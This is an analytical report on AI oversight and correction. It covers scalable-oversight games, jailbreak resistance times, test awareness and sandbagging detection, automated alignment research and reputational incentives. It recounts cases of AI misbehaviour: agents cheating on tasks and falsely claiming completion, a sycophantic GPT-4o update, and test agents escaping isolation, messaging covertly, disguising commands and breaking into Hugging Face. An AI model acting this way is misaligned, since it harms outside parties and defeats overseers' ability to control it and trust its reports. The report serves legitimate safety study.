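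The researchers tested models on four games. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest model is 400 general points above the first overseer.

| Game | Overseer's task | What happened as models improved | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify a hidden enemy | Both sides improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
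| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improved, the side planting faults faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors improved, escaping AIs did not | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

Debate favours the overseer because if both debaters get better at arguing, their gains cancel out, while a better judge makes fewer mistakes. In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts with an advantage, because it is hard to plant a fault that works and still leaves the program passing its ordinary tests. Stronger models managed this more often, which reduced the advantage, but they were no better at hiding the faults. In Wargames, stronger AIs used much the same strategies as weaker ones, which may be why they escaped no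 more often. The overseer's low success rate there suggests that the escaping AI started well ahead, in which case an overseer that improves faster could still lose for a long time.

The success rates assume that developers can cross the 400-point gap in stages. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. All the stages have to succeed, so adding more of them helps only if each becomes much easier. Suppose both sides improve at the same rate, but overseers start with a 400-point advantage. A single stage across the whole gap then succeeds 50% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the advantage, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time, and two stages both succeed 6% of the time.

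Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the whole process regularly and any failure means losing control permanently. Suppose each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, much more often than in any of the four games. The chance that they are still in control falls below half after the fourteenth attempt. That takes seven years at two attempts a year, or three and a half if faster growth requires four.

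The percentages are not estimates for real AI systems, because the games are simple, the researchers told the models to deceive, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. The advice that follows from the games is more useful: developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from each improvement in AI than the system it oversees.

### How long safeguards hold out

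The best evidence that defences have improved is how long UK AISI's experts take to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that should both have refused to help with biological misuse. The experts broke the first in ten minutes with a public attack. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the improvement to additional safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and more effort by companies to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Adversarial testing therefore helped make the second system harder to break.

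Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and both came from the best-defended part of the field. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), an AISI researcher gives times for other comparisons.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
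| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, on the same system | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are especially hard to protect. Users can cheaply remove the training that makes such a model refuse and switch off any filters around it. The developer also can't patch copies already on other people's computers.

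These weak systems matter because a criminal can use any model that is capable enough for the crime, including a poorly defended one. UK AISI cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading systems therefore delay misuse, and AISI hopes that society can use the delay to prepare. Faster capability growth could shorten that delay. If open models always trailed by the same amount of capability, doubling the growth rate would halve their lag in months.

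A more capable model is not necessarily much harder to jailbreak. In a public competition to attack AI agents, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship between a target's capability and its resistance (R² = 0.83), after excluding four unusual Llama models. Their study used the same AI attackers and safety instructions for every target, while the competition used human attackers, who can change their approach. The study's targets also ranged from a tiny model to one of the best of 2025, which would make an effect of capability easier to see.

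The two results are compatible if capability helps a little and a company's investment in safeguards helps much more. Davies draws that conclusion from AISI's tests, and the unusual Llama models fit it too. Capability growth will probably not make models resistant to misuse unless companies also invest in safeguards.

Davies calls breaking time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the skill of the testers, who have also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that held for seven hours in 2025 might not last as long now. The cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also took hours rather than days. They involved a different type of misuse, so their times don't show that safeguards have stopped improving, but they don't suggest that improvement has continued at the earlier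 pace either.

OpenAI's own tests suggest a further improvement with GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of not being refused, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has filters outside the model and looks for abuse afterwards. Still, the refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks is a less informative measure of the risk from a determined attacker than the time an expert needs to invent a new attack.

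### When the model recognises the test

A successful jailbreak reveals a weakness whether or not the model knows it is being tested. Test awareness is a bigger problem when the model behaves well.

Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see deception in only 0.4% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. At the same recognition rate, ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes 1.5 million trials instead of 300,000. Only the trials the model doesn't recognise count, and testers usually can't tell which those are.

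Testers usually measure test awareness by counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, did this for OpenAI. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often, and the count can't distinguish between the two. The count also becomes less useful if models learn to leave such remarks out of their reasoning, as Astra already tends to do with incriminating information.

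Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a program that checked each of the auditor's messages before the tested model saw it and sent implausible ones back to be rewritten. Researchers also rewrote the situations, adding specific names and places and making the opportunities for misconduct less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced spoken test awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the program alone and 21.7% for the rewritten situations alone. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to have fallen too but does not know by how much.

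If real awareness also fell by 47.3%, the model in the example would recognise about 42% of tests instead of 80%. Testers would then see deception in about 1.2% of cases, much closer to the true 2% but still too low.

More realistic tests can also miss misconduct that cruder ones would provoke. Several models took less initiative in the new tests, likely because some of them missed the opportunity for misconduct. Researchers who read the transcripts found that it came later and among more ordinary material. Testers also can't remove every clue that a scenario is a test. They can fix a user who behaves oddly or a tool that contradicts itself, but they can't test whether a model will abuse secret information without giving it secret information.

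Petri 3.0 has an optional add-on that runs tests with the instructions and software the model would have in actual use, which Anthropic says makes the test surroundings much more realistic. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but it has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders can regard the results as neutral. AISI uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

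Researchers can also look for awareness inside the model, as Anthropic did in its blackmail test of Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI similarly trained small classifiers to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from a model's internal activity. It compared them with monitors that read the model's answers and reasoning. In small models, the classifiers worked well on easy and hard tasks, while the monitors got worse as tasks became harder. On a larger model doing a more complicated task, both were less accurate. A likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on difficult work, and a monitor can confuse these with deliberate ones.

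As of its trends report, AISI had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to. That is reassuring about the models it tested, but less so about later ones, because the methods for catching sandbagging already worked less well on harder tasks.

Monitoring real work avoids the problem of artificial surroundings. OpenAI says it monitors everything that Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning. The company also requires a model to go through alignment tests, which can block its use, before staff start working with it. Monitoring can catch behaviour that those tests miss, but only once the model has access to real systems. It can prevent damage if it stops a harmful action partway through, whereas reviewing the record afterwards helps the developer learn about the flaw sooner, but only after the first failure.

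## Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research

Monitoring and red-teaming can show a developer that a model is misbehaving. Someone still has to work out why, how to train the model to stop, and how to build tests that it can't recognise as tests. AI can do some of that research, but it can also do research that makes the next model more capable. If it speeds up capability research more, correction could fall further behind even if it gets faster every year.

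### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for relying on AI for safety work in his 2025 essay "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI does more of the work of building even more capable AI. In the safety loop, it does more of the work of handling advanced AI safely, which includes alignment research as well as estimating risks, monitoring other systems, improving cybersecurity and helping companies and governments coordinate.

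Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025) gives a simple model of how the loops interact. A developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, which is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. The developer has to keep the frontier within the safety range. The safety loop can help by extending the range quickly enough, or by holding back the frontier until the range catches up. Carlsmith worries most about a case where huge numbers of fast AI workers push the frontier forward while a few slow human researchers try to extend the range.

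Carlsmith thinks one range of AI capability is especially valuable for safety work, and calls it the "sweet spot". Systems in this range could help enormously with safety, but people's countermeasures could still stop them from taking over the world. Systems above it could disempower people if they tried. Restricting what those systems can do would no longer be enough, so people would depend on the systems' motives. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is especially important to slow down in the sweet spot.

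The growth rate determines how long developers stay in that range. If the range covers 14 points on a capability index, developers have a year in it when capability grows 14 points a year, but only six months when it grows 28. AI would then have to do safety work twice as fast to get the same amount done. Better countermeasures can widen the range, since a system that could break out of a poorly defended data centre may be safe to use in a well-defended one. But developers can't find the upper limit by letting a system try to take over, so they could pass it without knowing.

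Carlsmith's main goal for this period is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that people should aim for this before they try to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. A safe superintelligence could also do this research, so building the AI researcher can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, and it is probably much easier. The AI researcher could then do the remaining work faster than people could, with people still checking the results.

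### Carlsmith's objections and his answers

Carlsmith sees three fundamental ways this plan could fail. People may be unable to get good safety research out of a capable AI, or to tell whether the research is good. The AI may sabotage safety research while doing honest work on everything else. And an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to escape or seize power.

In his next essay, Carlsmith proposes to address the problem of judging the research by starting with research that experiments can check. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods for overseeing AI, on how training in one setting affects behaviour in another, and on what happens inside models. People could then use the results to judge work that no experiment can settle.

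Sabotage is mainly a danger if the AI is scheming, meaning covertly working towards goals its developers would reject. In 2025, Carlsmith thought existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first good automated researchers plausibly wouldn't scheme either if developers built them in much the same way. Anthropic has since put less weight on one argument for a similar conclusion, because its models have become more capable. Carlsmith also suggests giving AI limited, short-term tasks that don't require long-term goals, and using AI to develop better ways to detect and prevent scheming.

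If those measures fail, developers could still get safety work from an AI that may be scheming, as long as they can check the work very thoroughly and block the AI's chances of escaping or manipulating people. Carlsmith says this idea "should scare us" and that developers should look for a different plan first. If they try it, they should use the AI mainly to find out how to build one that isn't scheming.

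Carlsmith has much less to offer on the practical objections that developers may not have enough time, or may not give the work enough computing power, money and staff. He answers only that they have to invest the resources and make the time, which means restraining capability growth. He wants restraint even if automation succeeds, because doing a great deal of alignment research during an explosion in capability would still be extremely dangerous.

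Some critics reject the idea of two loops. One of them, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, argued in an online discussion that there is obviously a capability loop but no safety loop in the same sense. On this view, safety research is at a permanent disadvantage, each advance in capability is likely to widen the gap, and only something like a pause would plausibly give safety an edge.

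Capability research produces more capable AI, which speeds up further research on both capability and safety. Safety research mostly doesn't make safety researchers faster, so its speed-up depends on capability progress. It does speed itself up somewhat, because a developer can give more work to an AI it has good reason to trust, but the developer can use that AI for capability research too.

Carlsmith partly concedes this. He agreed with a commenter that it was very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. He was also very worried that the least cautious developers would push ahead too early.

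### Why safety research may be harder to check

The argument that AI speeds up capability research more than safety research has three premises, each at least partly true: capability research is easier to measure, AI speeds up measurable work more, and mistakes in safety research are harder to catch and do more harm.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge its quality. Capability and safety research both include all three, but in different proportions.

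| How people judge it | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| A number improves | Better predictions of internet text | Lower rates of flattery or reward hacking |
| Experiments test it | Explaining why a training method works | Testing a method of oversight |
| People argue about it | An overall plan for building advanced AI | The overall case that a new system is safe |

Capability researchers can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that alignment researchers can't test what they most care about this way, because they can't put a very capable model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the model in real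 use. Carlsmith agrees that this kind of judgement is hard to check, but he thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. In some ways it is easier than biology, because researchers can inspect and change every part of a model and repeat an experiment quickly.

AI probably speeds up work more when the results are easy to measure, since developers can train a model directly on the measure and quickly see which of its ideas succeed. But bad measures hinder capability research too. A model that rigs its tests is no more useful for building a faster training program than for building a safer one. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on this problem, because they also want AI to design products and cure diseases. Their solutions might carry over to alignment research, but could come too late if capability research speeds up first.

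The premise about mistakes seems the most important. A capability team can usually start again after a failed training run, but an alignment team that wrongly concludes a model is safe may not get another chance. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated research could lead to this mistake even if the AI isn't scheming. Training an AI on human approval teaches it to avoid the errors people notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people miss. Some will also be errors no human would make. For example, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

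Another danger is combining results that share a weakness. Suppose a developer has three tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the model recognises all three as tests in 2% of cases and behaves well, it passes all three at least 2% of the time, which is at least 20 times as often. The overall conclusion would then be much too optimistic, even if each test were as accurate as its designers claim. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI do most of the research, because the copies share the same training.

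They cite developers' own tests as evidence that models already produce misleading work on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. The testers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how often misleading work in real safety research would get past a reviewer. Human researchers make hidden mistakes too, and nobody has measured whether those made by AI are harder to find.

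Lermen is more pessimistic. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, he argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research while oversight breaks down, and that this could lead to a lethal failure people can't recover from. The experiments so far support part of this argument, because AI has done far better at safety research with a clear measure of success than at safety research without one.

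### Automated work on failures that people can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of training misbehaviour out of other models. The study, which came partly from Anthropic, covered ten failures:

- flattery, or agreeing with a user's false belief
- giving in to jailbreaks
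- prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

The target models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. Each researcher could also read the others' results and build on their code.

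The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards balanced improvement. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another counts as 40%, rather than the 50% a simple average would give, and a method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

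The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures, and the highest-scoring method for each also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On the small models, they worked in nearly all of the conversations that Anthropic's Petri tool used to probe for misconduct. In a separate check, training against only one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over, so people had to supply several good measures of the same failure.

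For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had published on at least one of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

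Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The agents could test an idea, see its score and try again, but the human researchers submitted theirs without seeing any results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

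The AI agents were still much cheaper than people. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, not counting the chips they used for training. One human researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. Even if people have better ideas on average, a developer can afford to try many more ideas from AI.

Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction, but the agents in both groups had read the same human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of that research from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agents seem to have replaced the person who chooses what to try next more than the researchers whose work they read.

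A smaller experiment came closer to the process Carlsmith has in mind, in which each AI helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought the early model's score in Petri audits of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet was trying to improve that particular score, while Anthropic's full training had to address many other kinds of behaviour.

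Chen and colleagues confirmed that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others tried to copy a benchmark's format in their training data or to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

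The study's checks for cheating show how hard it is to avoid shared weaknesses. Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before each run and made the final decision on suspected cheating, so it could have made the same mistake in all three roles. The hidden benchmark was a stronger safeguard because the operating system kept the agents from reading it. Developers will have fewer such safeguards when the research has no answer to hide.

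These results are good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known failures, but in each case people had already noticed the failure, defined it and built tests for it. For a new kind of deception, those steps might take up most of the correction time. The study also didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

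### The same model on open-ended research

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what counted as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

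Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit, and internet access. Both completed all the engineering without human help, but neither made substantial progress on its question. The original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' initial ideas were similar to the human researchers'. The agents then tested them on small or artificial datasets, got inconclusive negative results and presented these as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

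Better criticism alone wouldn't have fixed the papers. Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. They never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. An automated safety researcher with the same habit could write a report full of sensible caveats about a fix that doesn't work.

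Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Neither paper tested safety research in particular, so the results don't show that AI is worse at safety research than at capability research. Capability researchers also have to choose good questions and abandon bad approaches, so weak AI judgement would slow them down too. The results suggest an asymmetry only if safety research depends more on this kind of judgement, as Bowkis and colleagues believe.

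### How much labour and computing power safety would need

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models now rise 1.9 times as fast, but there is no similar estimate for safety. The 6.4 hours in the study by Chen and colleagues can't be turned into one, because nobody measured how long people would have taken to reach the same result. A proper comparison would time similar teams with and without AI, both on correcting flaws and on improving capability, and have outsiders check the results.

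Until someone does this, we can only work out what different assumptions would imply. Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times as fast and doesn't speed up open-ended work at all. If 80% of capability research is measurable, capability research would become about 3.6 times as fast. If only half of safety research is measurable, safety research would become about 1.8 times as fast. Capability research would get about twice the speed-up, even though AI is equally good at measurable work in both fields.

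A company could make up for this by giving safety a larger share of its researchers and AI workers. If it had 10% of them on safety before, it would need about 18% to keep the same balance between the two kinds of progress. That seems feasible, but it assumes that twice as many workers do twice as much safety research. They might not if the work depends on a few people with unusually good judgement, or on experiments that have to be run one after another.

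Outsiders don't know what share of their resources AI companies devote to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment. In an online debate, one safety researcher predicted that alignment would receive 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risks looked, while his opponent expected 1% to 5%. Companies could report these shares without revealing how they train their models, but they would have to agree on what counts as safety, because some work, such as stopping a model from rigging its tests, makes the model both safer and more useful.

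If AI labour became abundant, even a modest share of it could do a huge amount of safety research. In the discussion with the critic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another participant imagined a company whose AI does the equivalent of 3 million years of human work each year, with each copy working 50 times as fast as a person. If 20% of that labour went to safety, it would do about as much work in two months as 10,000 top experts could do in eight years. He stressed that the numbers were very uncertain. He also assumed that the AI was already trustworthy and better than human experts at research that is hard to check. The critic objected that this assumed the answer to much of the question.

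Computing power may run short even when labour doesn't. Chen and colleagues could try so many ideas because each took only half an hour of training on one chip. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability once the remaining failures appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days, 150 trials run five at a time would take 90 days. Adding automated researchers wouldn't shorten that unless the company also added chips to run more trials at once.

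## How reputation corrects AI developers, and when it fails

A company can't build or sell its next model with the chips it sets aside for safety research. It may still set them aside if it expects to lose more by neglecting safety, because customers, staff, investors or governments would stop trusting it.

### Reputation as a repeated game

A restaurant beside a motorway can serve bad food for years because few of its customers would have come back anyway, but a restaurant that depends on regulars would lose them. Game theorists call the second situation a repeated game. The same parties deal with each other many times, so anyone who cheats today risks losing business later.

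Suppose a company gains *G* by cutting a corner, for instance by skipping a month of tests to release a model before a competitor does. With probability *p*, outsiders find out after a delay of *D* years, and the company then loses future business worth *V*. Reputation deters the company if

*p* × *V* × e^(−(*r* + *u*)*D*) > *G*

The exponential term shrinks losses that come later. Part of this comes from *r*, the ordinary discount rate, because businesses value money next year less than money today. The rest comes from *u*, the rate at which future losses stop mattering to the company, which might happen because it gains such a large lead that customers and governments have to deal with it whether they trust it or not. The company expects losses to stop mattering in about ten years if *u* is 0.1, and in about six months if *u* is 2.

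The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The company gains 30 by cutting the corner and loses 100 if it is exposed, the chance of exposure is 50%, and *r* is 0.1.

| Situation | *u* | Delay before exposure | Deterrent | Enough to outweigh a gain of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 0.1 | 6 months | 45 | Yes |
| Race for a decisive lead | 2 | 6 months | 17.5 | No |
| The same race, with quick exposure | 2 | 1 month | 42 | Yes |

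To deter the company, outsiders have to expose it within about three months in the race, compared with two and a half years without it. If exposure took at least six months, its probability in the race would have to rise from 50% to about 86% to deter the company.

Faster capability growth probably raises *u*, and may raise *G*, because a lead of a few months is worth more when models improve quickly. But if growth also makes a company's future more valuable, the company has more to lose, which raises *V*, and AI could help outsiders find faults sooner. The condition also depends on what the company's leaders believe. If they are convinced the race will be over in a year, they will act as though *u* is high even if they are wrong.

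### Frequent choices and noisy evidence

Quick exposure always helps in this model, because exposure proves that the company cut a corner. Real evidence is noisier, because luck as well as care affects how a company does in a given month.

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) studied partners who get only imperfect evidence of whether the others are cooperating. They compared three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period before partners can change their actions, and a shorter lag before the accumulated evidence comes out. All three would have the same effect if the partners could see everything. When the evidence is imperfect, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two make it harder when the interest rate is already small.

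One reason is that evidence gets more reliable as it accumulates. Suppose a careful company has one embarrassing incident a month on average, a careless one has two, and the incidents are independent. If customers left after any month with two or more incidents, the careful company would lose customers in 26% of months and the careless one in 59%. If they instead judged once a year and left after 18 or more incidents, the careful company would lose customers in 6% of years and the careless one in 91%. A company has less reason to be careful if it expects to lose customers however careful it is.

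AI companies that informally keep to the same safety standard are in a similar position to these partners. Each sees only hints of whether the others are following it. When they release models every few months, nobody has long to study one before the next arrives, so a company may wrongly suspect a competitor of abandoning the standard and abandon it in response.

Waiting for better evidence doesn't solve the problem in a race, though. With *u* at 2, a year's delay would shrink the threatened loss to 12% of its value. Pearce and colleagues' result holds when the interest rate is small, and *u* acts like a very high interest rate. Only evidence that is both quick and reliable will deter a company in a race, and outsiders are unlikely to get such evidence by counting public incidents.

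### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the release began.

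OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. The company had made several changes to the model's training that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it.

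Users' approval therefore helped cause a fault that their complaints later helped end. Conditions were close to ideal for reputation to correct it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and anyone could recognise the flattery, so exposure was almost certain and took only days. OpenAI also had an older version ready to restore. A model that flattered users more subtly, pleasing most and seriously harming a few, would have done just as well in the trial and drawn far fewer complaints.

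OpenAI says it acted on early usage, internal signals and user feedback, so outsiders can't tell how much of its haste came from embarrassment and how much from wanting a better product. Reputation may have had more influence on what the company disclosed. The programmer Simon Willison criticised its first statement as "relatively thin". Three days after that statement, OpenAI published a much fuller one, which Willison (2025) compared to a good engineering report on a system failure. In it, the company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when users liked the model.

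That promise was necessary because a written rule had not been enough. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy. The dispute over agreeable chatbots continued, and by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. The suits cover much more than one bad update, but they suggest that withdrawing that update dealt only with the most obvious form of the problem.

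### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions through Artifactory, an internal store they were allowed to install software from.

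The dates up to 26 August come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using such notes, as well as cases of forbidden internet access |
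| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes Artifactory offline, revokes the agents' credentials and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
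| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside researchers publish separate reports |
| September | US senators from both parties question OpenAI |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sends OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas |
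| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The outside researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but believed that the test's automated scorer would also check their methods. The attack seems to have been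 mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

This differed from the first public account on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions. If agents were only after the answers, a company could fix the problem by locking the answers away. These agents already had the answers and were looking for ways to make cheating look like honest work, so the company also had to change what it rewarded. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to get past, so attacking another company did not raise their score.

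Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had disguised some of their own commands in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though only on a small scale. An investigator who relied only on the agents' records could have missed part of what the agents did.

### What OpenAI changed and why

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. As with Anthropic's missing contractor filters, the company had the tool but had not used it where it was needed. About eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting in late May and containment on 20 July.

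OpenAI has since required this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also isolated its test computers more strictly and begun rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken. Staff should now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

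These measures cost OpenAI time and money, and it had not taken them when the warnings were private. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the failure to act on those warnings as the main revelation of the technical report. In early July, staff responded to a serious compromise of Artifactory by repairing it and restarting the tests within two days. OpenAI responded much more strongly after the agents had harmed another company and the public knew about it.

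That contrast is only moderate evidence that reputation caused the change, because the later events were also more serious. By 19 July the agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which would have been a good reason to tighten security even if nobody outside the company had found out. OpenAI also cites the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra models as a reason for the new safeguards.

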